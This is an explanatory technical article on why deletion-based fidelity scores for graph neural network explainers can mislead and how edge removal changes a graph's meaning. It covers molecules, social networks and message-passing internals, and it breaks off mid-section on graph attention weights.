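# Why deletion tests of explanations fail on graphs, and how to alter a graph validly

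## How deletion tests score an explanation of a graph prediction

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model that makes predictions from a graph, which is a set of nodes and the edges joining them. In chemistry, the nodes are atoms, the edges are bonds, and the model might predict whether a molecule is toxic. In fraud detection, the nodes can be payments and accounts. *GraphFramEx* (Amara, Ying and colleagues, 2022) studied an eBay graph of about 289,000 nodes, where an edge links a transaction to the email, shipping address or payment token used for it.

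A chemist who gets the output "toxic" from a GNN cannot tell which atoms led to it. Researchers have therefore built explainers, methods that score or select the parts of an input graph that led to a prediction. Telling a good explanation from a bad one is harder. In the most common approach, the deletion test, researchers remove the selected part, run the model again, and measure how much the output changes. The resulting score is called fidelity. Computing it doesn't require a known correct explanation, which real datasets rarely include. *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2023) lists four popular evaluation platforms that use fidelity.

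### Graphs and message passing

A program can store a graph as two tables. The adjacency matrix has a row and a column for every node, with a 1 where an edge joins two nodes and a 0 everywhere else. The feature matrix has one row of numbers per node. If the node is an atom, these numbers might encode its element.

A GNN turns these tables into a prediction by message passing, in which each node updates its state (a list of numbers, at first just its features) using messages from its neighbours. *GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019) breaks one round, or layer, into three computations. First, the network computes a message for every edge from the current states of the edge's two nodes. Each node then pools the messages from its neighbours, for example by adding them up. Finally, the network combines that pool with the node's old state to produce the new one. After one layer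 a node's state depends on its direct neighbours, and after three layers on everything up to three edges away, so a single edge can affect the states of nodes it does not touch.

How the model uses the nodes' final states depends on the task. In node classification, such as deciding whether one eBay transaction is fraudulent, the model reads the final state of that node, which only the surrounding neighbourhood can have influenced. In graph classification, such as deciding whether a molecule is toxic, the model merges the final states of all the nodes and predicts one label for the whole graph. As Ying and colleagues point out, an explanation of a node's label tends to be one connected piece, because a detached edge cannot influence the node. An explanation of a whole graph's label can have several separate pieces.

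### What an explainer returns

Most explainers return a number for each edge, and keeping the highest-scoring edges gives an explanation subgraph. Others select a subgraph directly.

Occlusion, the simplest example, removes one edge, records the change in the model's prediction as that edge's score, and restores the edge before removing the next. GNNExplainer, by Ying and colleagues, gives each edge a weight between 0 and 1 and tunes all the weights together by gradient descent so that the model still makes its original prediction from the weighted graph, with a penalty on the total weight. It then drops the edges with low weights and returns the rest as the explanation.

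Both methods find explanations by weakening or removing edges and measuring how the model's output changes. A deletion test scores those explanations with much the same operation, so if deletion gives misleading results on graphs, it could bias both the explanations and their scores in the same direction.

### The necessity and sufficiency scores

One can remove the explanation from the graph to test whether it was necessary for the prediction, or remove everything else to test whether it was sufficient.

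Write G for a graph, S for its explanation subgraph, G∖S for what is left when S is gone, and f(G)<sub>y</sub> for the probability that the model assigns to class y. For N test graphs, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks*, define the probability forms of the scores as

$$Fid^{+}_{prob} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[f(G_i)_{y_i} - f(G_i \setminus S_i)_{y_i}\right]$$

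$$Fid^{-}_{prob} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[f(G_i)_{y_i} - f(S_i)_{y_i}\right]$$

The necessity score Fid+ should be high, because losing the important part ought to hurt the prediction. The sufficiency score Fid- should be low, because the important part ought to carry the prediction alone. The accuracy forms replace each probability with a 1 if the model's top class, ŷ, equals y and a 0 if it does not:

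$$Fid^{+}_{acc} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\mathbb{1}(\hat{y}(G_i)=y_i) - \mathbb{1}(\hat{y}(G_i \setminus S_i)=y_i)\right]$$

$$Fid^{-}_{acc} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\mathbb{1}(\hat{y}(G_i)=y_i) - \mathbb{1}(\hat{y}(S_i)=y_i)\right]$$

The accuracy forms count only changes in the predicted class. In a two-class problem, they do not count a fall in that class's probability from 0.95 to 0.55, but the probability forms do.

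Papers compute "fidelity" in different ways. The class y may be the true label or the model's original prediction, and the GNN library PyTorch Geometric has a separate formula for each in its function *torch_geometric.explain.metric.fidelity*. Its true-label formula takes the absolute value of each change, whereas Yuan and colleagues keep the sign. If deletion makes ten correct predictions wrong and ten wrong predictions correct, the signed score is zero, while the absolute score counts twenty changes. Code also implements "remove" in several ways, such as dropping an edge or setting its weight to zero.

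### A worked example, and why size matters

Take a molecule with 20 edges that a model labels "toxic" with probability 0.90. Explainer A selects 4 edges. With those edges gone, the probability falls to 0.35, and with only those edges present it is 0.80. The necessity score is 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55 and the sufficiency score is 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10. In accuracy form the scores are 1 and 0, since removing the explanation flips the label and keeping it alone does not. (All the probabilities here are invented.)

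Explainer B selects 10 edges and beats A on both scores:

| Explanation | Edges | Probability with it removed | Probability with it alone | Fid+ | Fid- |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| B | 10 | 0.15 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.02 |
| B, cut to its top 4 | 4 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| The whole graph | 20 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.00 |

B scored better than A because it selected half the molecule. When B is limited to four edges, it scores worse than A on both measures. The last row uses the entire graph as the explanation, which explains nothing but scores better than every other row in the table. Zheng and colleagues call these scores "trivial optimal" and add that their own improved metrics do not solve the problem.

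Only the Fid- part of that perfect result is guaranteed, because keeping the whole graph changes nothing and Fid- is therefore exactly zero. Fid+, the necessity score, depends on what the model outputs for a graph with no edges left, and it could be low if that output is also "toxic". Usually, though, removing more of a graph changes the output more.

Merging the two scores does not help either. Amara and colleagues proposed a combined measure in *GraphFramEx*, the characterization score, which *A Survey of Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2022) gives as

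$$\frac{2 \times Fid^{+} \times (1 - Fid^{-})}{Fid^{+} + (1 - Fid^{-})}$$

This rewards explanations that do well on both counts. In the example, A scores 0.68, B scores 0.85 and the whole graph scores 0.89, so the whole graph still scores highest even though it is useless as an explanation.

The practical fix is to compare explainers only on explanations of equal size. Yuan and colleagues recommend fixing the sparsity, the share of the graph left out of the explanation (1 − 4/20 = 0.8 for A). *GraphFramEx* describes three ways to choose which edges to keep. Keeping every edge that scores above a cut-off is risky, because some explainers give many edges high scores and others give few, so their explanations differ in size. Keeping a fixed share of the edges treats explainers alike, but the explanation grows with the graph. A 30% share is 6 edges here and 60 in a graph of 200 edges. Keeping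 a fixed number of top edges avoids both problems but ignores how large the real cause might be.

### Two senses of "correct"

An explanation can be correct about the model, if it picks out what the model used, or about the world, if it picks out what people hold to be the true cause of the label. Amara, El-Assady and Ying (2023), in *GInX-Eval*, call these model-focused and phenomenon-focused explanations. An explanation can be correct in one sense but not the other. Suppose a model has learned to call large molecules toxic because most of the toxic ones in its training data were large. A chemist would accept an explanation that highlights a known toxic group, but it would misdescribe the model.

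Deletion tests are meant to measure the first sense. Yuan and colleagues write that explanations should find features "important for the model, not our humans". To measure the second sense, researchers compare the explanation with a known answer, such as a planted motif, a small pattern that they insert into an artificial graph to determine its label.

The correct explanation is sometimes uncertain even when a test treats it as known. Ying and colleagues tested GNNExplainer on molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations in bacteria. It highlighted carbon rings and the chemical groups NH<sub>2</sub> and NO<sub>2</sub>, and they counted all of these as correct. A year later Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*, used the same molecules to test PGExplainer, which trains one small network to score the edges of every graph. They observed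 that carbon rings occur in both classes and so cannot tell them apart. They therefore accepted only NH<sub>2</sub> and NO<sub>2</sub> as correct, which means a highlighted ring would count as a mistake in their test. Neither choice shows what the trained model used, and if it did rely on rings, the explainer was right to highlight them.

### The datasets that recur

This research often uses three datasets. Luo and colleagues built the artificial dataset BA-2Motifs from Barabási–Albert random graphs, in which new nodes are more likely to attach to nodes that already have many edges. They added a five-node "house" to half the graphs and a five-node ring to the other half, and this added shape, or motif, determines the class. Their paper reports 800 graphs in the text but 1,000 in a table, and PyTorch Geometric's *BA2MotifDataset* also contains 1,000. The graphs average 25 nodes and about 26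 edges, 5 or 6 of which belong to the motif. Every node has the same features, so the model can use only the graph's structure.

The other two consist of real molecules, and papers often confuse their names. Kersting, Kriege and colleagues (2016), in *Benchmark Data Sets for Graph Kernels*, list them separately:

| Dataset | Molecules | Average atoms | Average bonds | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
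| MUTAG | 188 | 17.9 | 19.8 | Debnath and colleagues, 1991 |
| Mutagenicity | 4,337 | 30.3 | 30.8 | Kazius and colleagues, 2005 |

MUTAG and Mutagenicity both label molecules by mutagenic effect. Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets, describes MUTAG as a narrow collection of nitroaromatic compounds. Ying and colleagues, and Luo and colleagues, write "MUTAG" but report 4,337 molecules, so they used Mutagenicity. The molecule count is the safest way to tell which dataset a paper used.

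Edge counts need a similar check. PyTorch Geometric stores each bond in MUTAG as two edges, one per direction, so it lists about 39.6 edges per molecule, twice the number of bonds. An explanation of "ten edges" may therefore cover as few as five bonds.

### The assumption behind the scores

Yuan and colleagues computed both scores for seven explainers and a random baseline, limiting every explanation to 30% of the graph. On BA-2Motifs, removing a random 30% lowered the model's probability by 0.49 on average, so a necessity score of 0.5 on this dataset is about what random selection achieves. PGExplainer had the best sufficiency score, 0.02, which means the part it selected was nearly enough for the prediction on its own. Yet removing that part lowered the probability by only 0.11, far less than removing edges at random.

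Taken at face value, the scores imply that the explanations contained almost everything the model needed, yet were mostly unnecessary for its predictions. This could happen if a graph had a second copy of the evidence outside the explanation, but each BA-2Motifs graph has only one motif. It could also happen if the model's output on the leftover pieces depends on something other than the missing evidence, and a deletion score cannot separate the two.

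Every deletion test depends on the model's output for the damaged graph being reliable, and Zheng and colleagues argue that it often isn't. Training makes a model accurate on graphs like those in its training data. Its output is unreliable for graphs unlike them, which are called out-of-distribution, even if it does well on new graphs of the familiar kind. Deletion readily produces out-of-distribution graphs. For example, an NO<sub>2</sub> group on its own has two bonds, while the average MUTAG molecule has about twenty, and training data made up of whole molecules contains no fragment that small.

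A deletion test uses the model's output on a fragment to draw a conclusion about the intact graph. Even an inaccurate output shows what the model does with the fragment, but that conclusion can still be wrong. In the worked example, deleting four edges lowered the probability from 0.90 to 0.35, which gives a necessity score of 0.55. If those edges held the evidence for "toxic", the drop measures their importance. But if the output changed because the 16-edge remainder is unlike any molecule the model was trained on, deleting four unimportant edges could have produced the same drop and the same score.

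## Why removing one edge can change a graph's meaning

Researchers borrowed the deletion test from work on images, where they black out part of a picture and check whether the prediction changes. The test works less well on graphs because removing an edge is cruder than changing a pixel.

### Pixels and edges

A pixel's brightness is nearly continuous, so a researcher can darken the pixel slightly, blur it or replace it with the average of its neighbours and still have a picture. An edge is either present or absent, so a researcher can't remove it slightly or replace it with a neutral value. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Post-hoc Explanations for Graph Neural Networks via Robustness Analysis*, argue that a tiny change to an image rarely moves it far from the training data, whereas adding or deleting a single edge can move a graph far from the data. It can also break regularities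 that the training graphs shared, such as their size or the number of edges per node.

During its search, GNNExplainer uses edge weights between 0 and 1, such as 0.5, instead of fully keeping or deleting each edge. But a model trained only on zeros and ones has never processed such weights. According to *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks*, intermediate values can add new meaning or noise to the graph. Nodes are easier to mask than edges. *MolCLR*, a training method for molecular models described in *Molecular Contrastive Learning of Representations via Graph Neural Networks* (2021), masks an atom by giving it a special value that no real atom has, but it can only delete a bond.

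One edge can also be a large share of a graph's edges. *An Efficient Loop and Clique Coarsening Algorithm for Graph Classification* (2024) reports that molecules in the benchmark NCI1 average about 30 atoms and 32 bonds, so one bond is about 3% of a molecule's bonds. One pixel is 0.002% of a 224 by 224 image. A connected graph of 30 nodes needs at least 29 edges, so removing more than about three bonds from a typical NCI1 molecule would disconnect it. Dense graphs are closer to images. The networks of scientific collaborators in the COLLAB dataset average 74 people and 2,458 edges, so one edge is 0.04% of the edges.

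Deletion tests have problems on images too, because blacked-out pictures are also out-of-distribution. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out parts of a flatworm photograph and gave the rest to ResNet-50, a standard image network. The network misclassified the photograph whether they hid the most relevant regions, the least relevant regions or random ones. One of its answers was "crossword puzzle", a label that fits the black squares rather than the worm. They also ran a deletion test on explanations from LIME, a method that scores image regions by switching them on and off. ResNet-50's predictions changed about equally fast whether they removed regions in the order of LIME's ranking for that network or in random order.

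The problem persists. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) show a brain scan that a model correctly labels "tumor", but the label changes to "healthy" when they mask regions that don't contain the tumour.

Images and graphs therefore differ in degree, and in what a researcher can use to replace the removed part. For images the options include blur, noise and random colours, although Jain and colleagues see no clear justification for any of them. They had more success with vision transformers, networks that process an image as a set of patches and can leave some out. When patches were left out, predictions stayed mostly stable, and researchers could use the deletion test to distinguish the model's own explanations from random ones.

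Sridhar and colleagues correct the model's output without changing the model. They fit a linear correction to the class scores, which takes six numbers when there are two classes, so that predictions on masked inputs match those on intact inputs. This reduced the bias on medical images, text and tables. They did not try it on graphs, and the fit treats every change in prediction as an error, even when masking removed evidence.

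Like the vision transformer, a GNN accepts inputs of different sizes, so a deleted part doesn't need a replacement. But each patch left in the transformer still carries a code for its position in the picture, whereas a node's position in a graph is defined entirely by its edges. Deleting an edge can therefore lengthen the shortest path between two nodes or disconnect them.

### One clique, one tree, fourteen edges

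An example graph consists of a clique and a tree, joined by one edge. The clique has four nodes, each connected to the other three, so it has six edges. The tree has eight nodes, seven edges and no loops. The graph's label is "contains a clique", which here means a clique of four nodes. Every graph in the training data was connected.

| Edge deleted | Number of such edges | Clique intact? | Graph connected? |
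|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the clique | 6 | No | Yes |
| Joining clique and tree | 1 | Yes | No |
| Inside the tree | 7 | Yes | No |

Deleting a clique edge makes the label false, because only two triangles with a common side remain. Deleting the joining edge or any tree edge leaves the label true but splits the graph in two, because each of these edges is the only route between the nodes it connects. Eight of the fourteen possible deletions therefore keep the label correct but produce a disconnected graph, and the training data contained none.

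In an invented example, a model gives "contains a clique" a probability of 0.97. Removing one of the clique edges lowers this to 0.40, and removing the joining edge lowers it to 0.30. The necessity scores are these drops, 0.57 and 0.67, so the joining edge ranks above the clique edge. Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2020) report a similar real case in *Contrastive Graph Neural Network Explanation*. Occlusion gave its highest score to an edge outside any clique, and they suspect that removing it disrupted the network's prediction by disconnecting the graph.

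A model's output might change after an edge is deleted for three reasons. The deletion may have removed evidence that the model used, which is what the test is supposed to measure. It may have changed the correct label, in which case a good model's output should change too. Or the remaining graph may be so unlike the training data that the output is unreliable, regardless of which edge was deleted. A necessity score combines these effects into a single number.

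Deleting a clique edge both removes evidence and changes the label, so a fall in the output seems reasonable. But a changed label can still distort the ranking of edges, as could happen in BA-2Motifs, an artificial dataset of houses and rings. The house is a square with a triangular roof, and has six edges. Deleting the edge between the square and the roof leaves a five-node ring, which is the motif of the other class, so the model now has positive evidence for "ring". Deleting any of the other five edges leaves a shape that belongs to neither class. The edge between the square and the roof could easily get a much higher score than the others, although all six are necessary to form the house.

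Removing an edge can change a graph's correct label even when the new graph still resembles those the model was trained on. *Bermuda Triangles* (2021) describes a dataset in which every graph has either exactly one triangle or none. The researchers generated random graphs and deleted triangle edges until each graph had at most one triangle. A deletion test that removes an edge from a graph's only triangle therefore moves the graph into the other class, using the same step that produced that class in the dataset.

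Lost evidence and unfamiliarity are harder to tell apart, even in the clique example. The clique node where the tree attaches has four edges, while the other three have three each. A model could have learned that a node with four edges usually means a clique. Deleting the joining edge would then remove evidence the model used, so the edge would deserve its score of 0.67, even though deleting it also disconnects the graph.

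### Knowing the correct label after an edit

A short program can check whether an altered graph still contains a clique. Most real graphs have no such check, and people cannot tell at a glance whether an alteration changed a graph's meaning, as they can with a photograph.

Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, got around this with artificial graphs. Each node belongs to one of two classes. The class sets the average of the node's features, and the chance of an edge between two nodes depends on whether their classes match. Because the researchers know this recipe, they can calculate a node's most probable class after any edit and use it as the correct label. They then compare it with the GNN's prediction, for nodes that the GNN classified correctly at the start:

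| After the edit | GNN keeps its prediction | GNN changes its prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Correct class unchanged | The desired result | Adversarial example |
| Correct class changed | Over-robustness | The GNN reacts to the new class |

An adversarial example is a small edit that fools a model without changing the right answer. Research on such attacks usually allows a fixed number of added or deleted edges and assumes that the right answer stays the same. Gosch and colleagues found that for most nodes, a large fraction of these permitted edits changed the correct class. Many nodes have so few edges that a small number of edits can cut them off from all their original neighbours. Preserving the overall distribution of edges per node does not help much, because swapping the ends of edges can rewire an entire graph without changing that distribution.

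Every GNN in the study also showed over-robustness: it kept its prediction on some graphs where the correct class had changed. If removing an edge changes the correct class but not the prediction, a deletion test gives that edge a necessity score near zero. The score is right about the model but misses the edge's effect on the correct class. The study concerns single nodes in mostly artificial graphs, and its edits include additions, so its results don't show how often a deletion test on molecules changes the correct label.

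### Molecules and social networks

In chemistry, a deletion can turn one substance into another or into a structure that doesn't exist. *MoCL* (Sun, Xing and colleagues, 2021) uses aspirin to show why random edits are risky. Aspirin contains a ring of six carbon atoms whose shared electrons make it unusually stable. Dropping one of these carbons breaks the ring and leaves a chain with quite different chemistry. Moving a bond can create a lactone, a new ring containing oxygen, and may drastically change the molecule's properties. Cutting out a small fragment such as methyl acetate leaves a model with little information about what the whole molecule does because, according to the paper, the same fragment occurs in aspirin, the heart drug digitoxin and vitamin C.

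Each kind of atom also forms a characteristic number of bonds, called its valence, which is normally four for carbon. Deleting a bond leaves both of its atoms one bond short unless hydrogen fills the gaps. The altered graph may still count as a valid but different molecule in a program that leaves hydrogen out of its graphs, but it breaks the rules of valence in one that lists every hydrogen.

An unfamiliar input can also hide the difference between a good explanation and a poor one. Fang and colleagues illustrate this with a molecule that causes mutations because of its NH<sub>2</sub> group. A poor explainer selects a harmless carbon–chlorine pair instead. Given only this pair, the GNN still outputs "mutagenic", so the pair gets an excellent sufficiency score.

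Social network graphs follow rules too. In COLLAB, as *From GNNs to Trees* (2025) explains, each graph contains one researcher, that researcher's collaborators, and the collaborations among them. The central researcher therefore has an edge to everyone. Deleting one of those edges normally leaves a graph that could not occur in the dataset, because it includes someone the researcher never worked with. Deleting an edge between two collaborators breaks no rule. In a graph of average size, only about 73 of the 2,458 edges involve the central researcher, so roughly 97% of single deletions break no rule. But a test that removes 30% of the edges removes more than 700, almost certainly including some of the central researcher's. It also lowers the average number of edges per person.

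The correct label can also change in REDDIT-BINARY, a dataset of Reddit threads in which nodes are users and edges are replies. The task is to separate question-and-answer threads from ordinary discussions. Faber and colleagues note that question-and-answer threads have a few experts who exchange replies with many users, while a discussion typically has a single central user. If a thread has two experts and the test deletes one, the remaining graph has one centre and may look more like a discussion.

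### Activity cliffs

Even a small edit that produces a real molecule can sharply change how strongly the molecule acts on a biological target. Chemists have long known of pairs of very similar molecules that differ in this way, which they call activity cliffs.

*GraphCliff* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2025) compares two molecules that are identical except at one site, where the first has a CH<sub>2</sub> group and the second has a C=O group. Chemists measure binding strength by the inhibitory constant K<sub>i</sub>, and a lower value means stronger binding. The first molecule has a K<sub>i</sub> of 4.1 nanomolar and the second has a K<sub>i</sub> of 127 nanomolar, so this single change weakens binding about 31-fold. *Investigating Graph Neural Networks and Classical Feature-Extraction Techniques* (2024) describes another pair, in which a small change strengthens binding almost 1,000-fold.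 The change may alter the molecule's three-dimensional shape, or hold it in the one shape that fits the target.

Cliffs are not rare in the data that chemists collect. *Exposing the Limitations of Molecular Machine Learning with Activity Cliffs* (van Tilborg, Alenicheva and Grisoni, 2022) assembled measurements for 30 targets and counted two molecules as a cliff if their potency differed at least tenfold and their similarity was above 90% on at least one of three measures. A software bug had mislabelled some pairs. In the corrected figures (van Tilborg, Alenicheva and Grisoni, 2023), which cover 48,714 molecules, between 9% and 54% of a target's molecules belong to at least one cliff, depending on the target. These percentages don't estimate the chance that a random edit crosses a cliff, because chemists choose which variants to make, and a molecule with dozens of similar partners counts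 if it forms a cliff with just one of them.

Activity cliffs usually involve swapping a group of atoms, not deleting an edge, but they show that an edit can be small, chemically valid and similar to the training data and still change the correct answer. Many proposed repairs of the deletion test assume otherwise. If a model's output changes sharply after such an edit, the new output may be correct.

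More often, GNNs miss the cliff. Kim and colleagues tested Chemprop, a widely used GNN for molecules, on the pair above. Its internal representations of the two molecules were almost the same, with a similarity of 0.997 where 1 means they point in the same direction. For the stronger binder, which was not in its training data, its prediction corresponds to a K<sub>i</sub> of about 19 nanomolar instead of 4.1, pulled towards the weaker molecule that was. Across the 30 targets, the average errors on cliff molecules were also higher than on the rest. The errors below are on a logarithmic scale, where 1 means a factor of ten:

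| Model | Error on cliff molecules | Error on other molecules |
|---|---|---|
| GraphCliff, the GNN that Kim and colleagues designed for cliffs | 0.757 | 0.619 |
| Support vector machine, a simpler method, using a list of substructures | 0.751 | 0.629 |
| Graph convolutional network (GCN), a standard GNN | 0.974 | 0.892 |
| Message passing neural network (MPNN), a standard GNN | 1.120 | 1.087 |

The two standard GNNs do badly on both groups, so cliffs explain only part of their error. Surendran and Miranda-Quintana (2026), in *How effective are contrastive learning-based approaches for activity-cliff prediction?*, used a newer method that trains GNNs to push the representations of cliff pairs apart. The representations separated better, but predictions on cliff molecules improved only slightly, and errors on them remained higher than on the test set as a whole.

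A tester can get some warning about where an edit risks a cliff, but structure alone gives little guidance on which replacement will leave the property unchanged. *Predicting Activity Cliffs for Autonomous Medicinal Chemistry* (Cuccarese, 2026) analysed 25 million pairs of molecules that differ by one small modification, across 50 targets. Its model ranked the most cliff-prone position in a molecule first 53% of the time, compared with 27% by chance. It was much worse at predicting which modification to make at that position. The rank correlation between predictions and measurements was 0.27, and it fell to −0.31 on molecules with unfamiliar core structures.

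*Quantitative Evaluation of Explainable Graph Neural Networks for Molecular Property Prediction* (2021) reports that popular explainers were good at finding regular substructures in molecules but poor at finding the atoms behind a cliff in realistic data. Some of that failure probably comes from the models, since GNNs predict cliffs so badly. An explainer cannot correctly point to atoms that did not affect the model's prediction.

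### Explaining with real graphs only

Faber and colleagues argue from the clique example that explanations should use only graphs that fit the distribution of the training data, a requirement they call Distribution Compliant Explanation. Their reasoning draws on adversarial attacks, in which someone searches for small edits that exploit a GNN's undefined behaviour on unfamiliar graphs. An explainer that deletes edges and keeps whichever deletion changes the output most runs much the same search, so it may find a weakness of the model instead of the reason for its prediction.

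CYCLIQ (from "cycles" and "cliques") is a dataset built to test explainers. Each graph is a random tree with either cycles or cliques attached, and its label is the type of shape attached. All nodes have the same features. A five-layer GCN trained on 80% of the 2,000 graphs reached 99% accuracy on the rest. The correct explanation is the set of edges in the attached shapes. If a graph has ten such edges, the explainer's accuracy is the share of the ten edges it scores highest that are in those shapes.

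| Method | Accuracy on cycles | Accuracy on cliques |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.41 | 0.58 |
| Occlusion | 0.39 | 0.86 |
| Sensitivity analysis | 0.36 | 0.87 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| CoGE | 0.78 | 0.99 |

Random guessing does fairly well because the attached shapes make up a large part of each graph. Occlusion is clearly better than chance on cliques but not on cycles. CoGE (Contrastive GNN Explanation), the method Faber and colleagues propose, does best on both.

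CoGE compares the graph with real graphs from the training data, without deleting anything, to find the nodes that set it apart from the other class. It uses optimal transport, which measures how much work it takes to turn one collection of points into another. Each node is a point located by its final state in the GNN, and it carries a weight. The weights in each graph add up to 1. Moving weight from a node in one graph to a node in the other takes work equal to the amount moved times the distance between their states, and the distance between the graphs is the least total work needed.

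Suppose each node's state is a single number. The graph has a tree node at 0 and a clique node at 5, and a graph from the other class has nodes at 0 and 1. If every node has a weight of one half, the tree node's weight stays at 0 and the clique node's weight moves from 5 to 1, so the distance between the graphs is 0.5 × 4 = 2. If we lower the clique node's weight to 0.1 and raise the tree node's to 0.9, then 0.5 of the tree node's weight stays at 0 and 0.4 moves to 1, while the clique node's 0.1 moves from 5 to 1. The distance falls to 0.4 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 0.8. Shifting weight off the clique node brought the graphs closer, which marks it as the part with no counterpart in the other class.

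CoGE searches for the weights w that do this best. It finds the k most similar training graphs with a different label, the set D, and the k most similar with the same label, the set S, where k is 10. With d for the transport distance and G<sub>w</sub> for the graph with its new weights, it solves

$$w^{*}=\arg\min_{w}\left[\frac{1}{k}\sum_{H\in D} d(G_w,H)-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{H\in S} d(G_w,H)+d(G_w,G)\right]$$

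The first term lowers the weight of nodes that have no match in the other class, and the second lowers the weight of nodes that have a match in the same class. The third keeps the weights close to equal unless a change brings a clear benefit. The nodes that end up with low weight are the explanation. In the experiments, the first term contributed most to the results. Replacing optimal transport with a plain distance between the average states of the two graphs lowered accuracy, though the method still beat the older ones.

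The evidence from real data consists of a few examples. In molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations, CoGE highlighted NO<sub>2</sub>, a known cause, along with a nearby carbon next to an oxygen. NO<sub>2</sub> also occurs in a few non-mutagenic molecules, but the combination appeared only in mutagenic ones. In a Reddit question-and-answer thread, CoGE highlighted the central users and the users connected to them.

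The CYCLIQ results support the argument against deletion less than they seem to. Sensitivity analysis measures how strongly the output responds to tiny changes in the input and never deletes an edge, yet its accuracies are almost the same as occlusion's. Unfamiliar graphs therefore cannot fully explain the failure on cycles. The GCN may instead detect cliques and output "cycle" whenever it finds none. The cycle edges would then contain no evidence that the model used, and an explainer would be right to leave them out. The occlusion in the table also removes all of a node's edges at once and ranks edges by summing node scores, so it does not directly measure the effect of deleting a single edge.

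This short workshop paper used one artificial dataset and one network architecture for its measurements, and it computed the accuracies on the 1,600 graphs used to train the network. Accuracy varied a good deal from graph to graph, with a standard deviation of about 0.2 on cycles for most methods.

CoGE can find nodes whose states differ between the classes, but because it uses only real graphs, it can't show that the prediction depends on those differences. The last step of the GNN, which turns the states into a prediction, may not use the differences. CoGE's score of 0.78 on cycles shows only that the states of cycle nodes are distinctive. Testing whether the prediction depends on them requires altering the graph and running the model again.

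## What removing an edge does inside the network

*What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* (Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni, 2026) distinguishes two ways to run a GNN without an edge, which papers often describe in the same words. Structural deletion takes the edge out of the graph, so the network recomputes everything that depends on which edges exist, such as how many neighbours each node has. Message suppression leaves the edge in the graph and sets its message to zero. A third operation, feature zeroing, replaces a node's features with zeros and leaves its edges in place.

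All three block information from the removed part. Structural deletion can also change the weights on the remaining messages, so the change in output combines the two effects.

### A node that averages its messages

Suppose node v averages the messages from its neighbours a, b and c, which send 2, 4 and 9. The average is 5. A researcher now removes the edges from a and b.

Under structural deletion, v has one neighbour left and the average is 9. Under message suppression, v still has three neighbours, two of which send zero, so the average is (0 + 0 + 9)/3 = 3. The surviving message has a weight of 1 in the first case and 1/3 in the second. If the model's output were simply v's value, the necessity score would be 5 − 9 = −4 under structural deletion and 5 − 3 = 2 under suppression, so the same two edges would seem to lower the output in the first test and raise it in the second.

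Feature zeroing also gives 3 here, if each message is just the sender's features. The results differ in the next layer because node a still receives messages from its other neighbours, so its state is no longer zero and it passes their information on to v. Zeroing a node also affects every message it sends, not only the one to v, and its remaining edges can still reveal what the node was.

| Operation | Is the edge still in the graph? | Weights on the other messages |
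|---|---|---|
| Structural deletion | No | Recomputed without the edge |
| Message suppression | Yes | Computed as if the edge were intact |
| Feature zeroing | Yes | Unchanged if they depend only on the edges; attention weights can change |

### When deletion and suppression agree

Di Mauro and colleagues write one layer of message passing as

$$h_v^{(l+1)}=\phi\Big(h_v^{(l)},\ \mathrm{AGG}_{(u,v)\in E}\big[c_{uv}(E,H^{(l)})\,\psi(h_u^{(l)},h_v^{(l)})\big]\Big)$$

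Here h<sub>v</sub><sup>(l)</sup> is the state of node v after l layers, H<sup>(l)</sup> contains the states of all nodes, and E is the set of edges. The function ψ computes the message from u to v, c<sub>uv</sub> is the weight on that message, AGG pools the weighted messages, and φ combines the result with v's previous state. Because c<sub>uv</sub> can depend on E, removing one edge can change the weight on another edge's message.

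They prove that structural deletion and message suppression give exactly the same output if every layer meets two conditions and the final prediction uses only the nodes' final states:

1. Adding zero messages to the pool never changes the result.
2. The weight on a message does not depend on which other edges exist.

The proof goes layer by layer. Both runs start from the same node features, so the surviving edges carry the same messages. Those messages have the same weights by the second condition, and the extra zeros under suppression make no difference by the first. Every node therefore ends the layer in the same state in both runs, and the argument repeats for the next layer.

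The graph isomorphism network (GIN), a common architecture for classifying graphs, meets both conditions. *GraphNNK* (2026) gives its update as

$$h_v^{(k)}=\mathrm{MLP}\Big((1+\epsilon)\,h_v^{(k-1)}+\sum_{u\in N(v)}h_u^{(k-1)}\Big)$$

where N(v) is the set of v's neighbours, ε is a learned number and MLP is a small ordinary neural network. The layer adds up its messages, each with a weight of 1. In the example, node v would pool 9 under deletion and 0 + 0 + 9 = 9 under suppression.

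The graph convolutional network (GCN) also adds up its messages, so it meets the first condition, but it fails the second. It weights the message from u to v by 1/√(d<sub>u</sub>d<sub>v</sub>), where d is a node's number of neighbours plus one. The extra one counts the self-loop, an edge that carries the node's previous state back to itself. If v has three neighbours and c has only v, the weight between them is 1/√(2 × 4) ≈ 0.35. Deleting v's other two edges raises it to 1/√(2 × 2) = 0.5 in both directions, so c also receives a stronger message from v, even though c's only edge is unchanged. The weight on v's own previous state doubles from 1/4 to 1/2.

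GATv2 fails the second condition too. It is a graph attention network, which learns how much weight each node should give each neighbour, and *How Attentive are Graph Attention Networks?* (2021) introduced it so that the ranking of neighbours could differ from node to node. *Gating and Learnable Temperature for Graph Attention Mechanisms* (2026) writes the weights in such networks as

$$\alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp(e_{ij})}{\sum_{r}\exp(e_{ir})}$$

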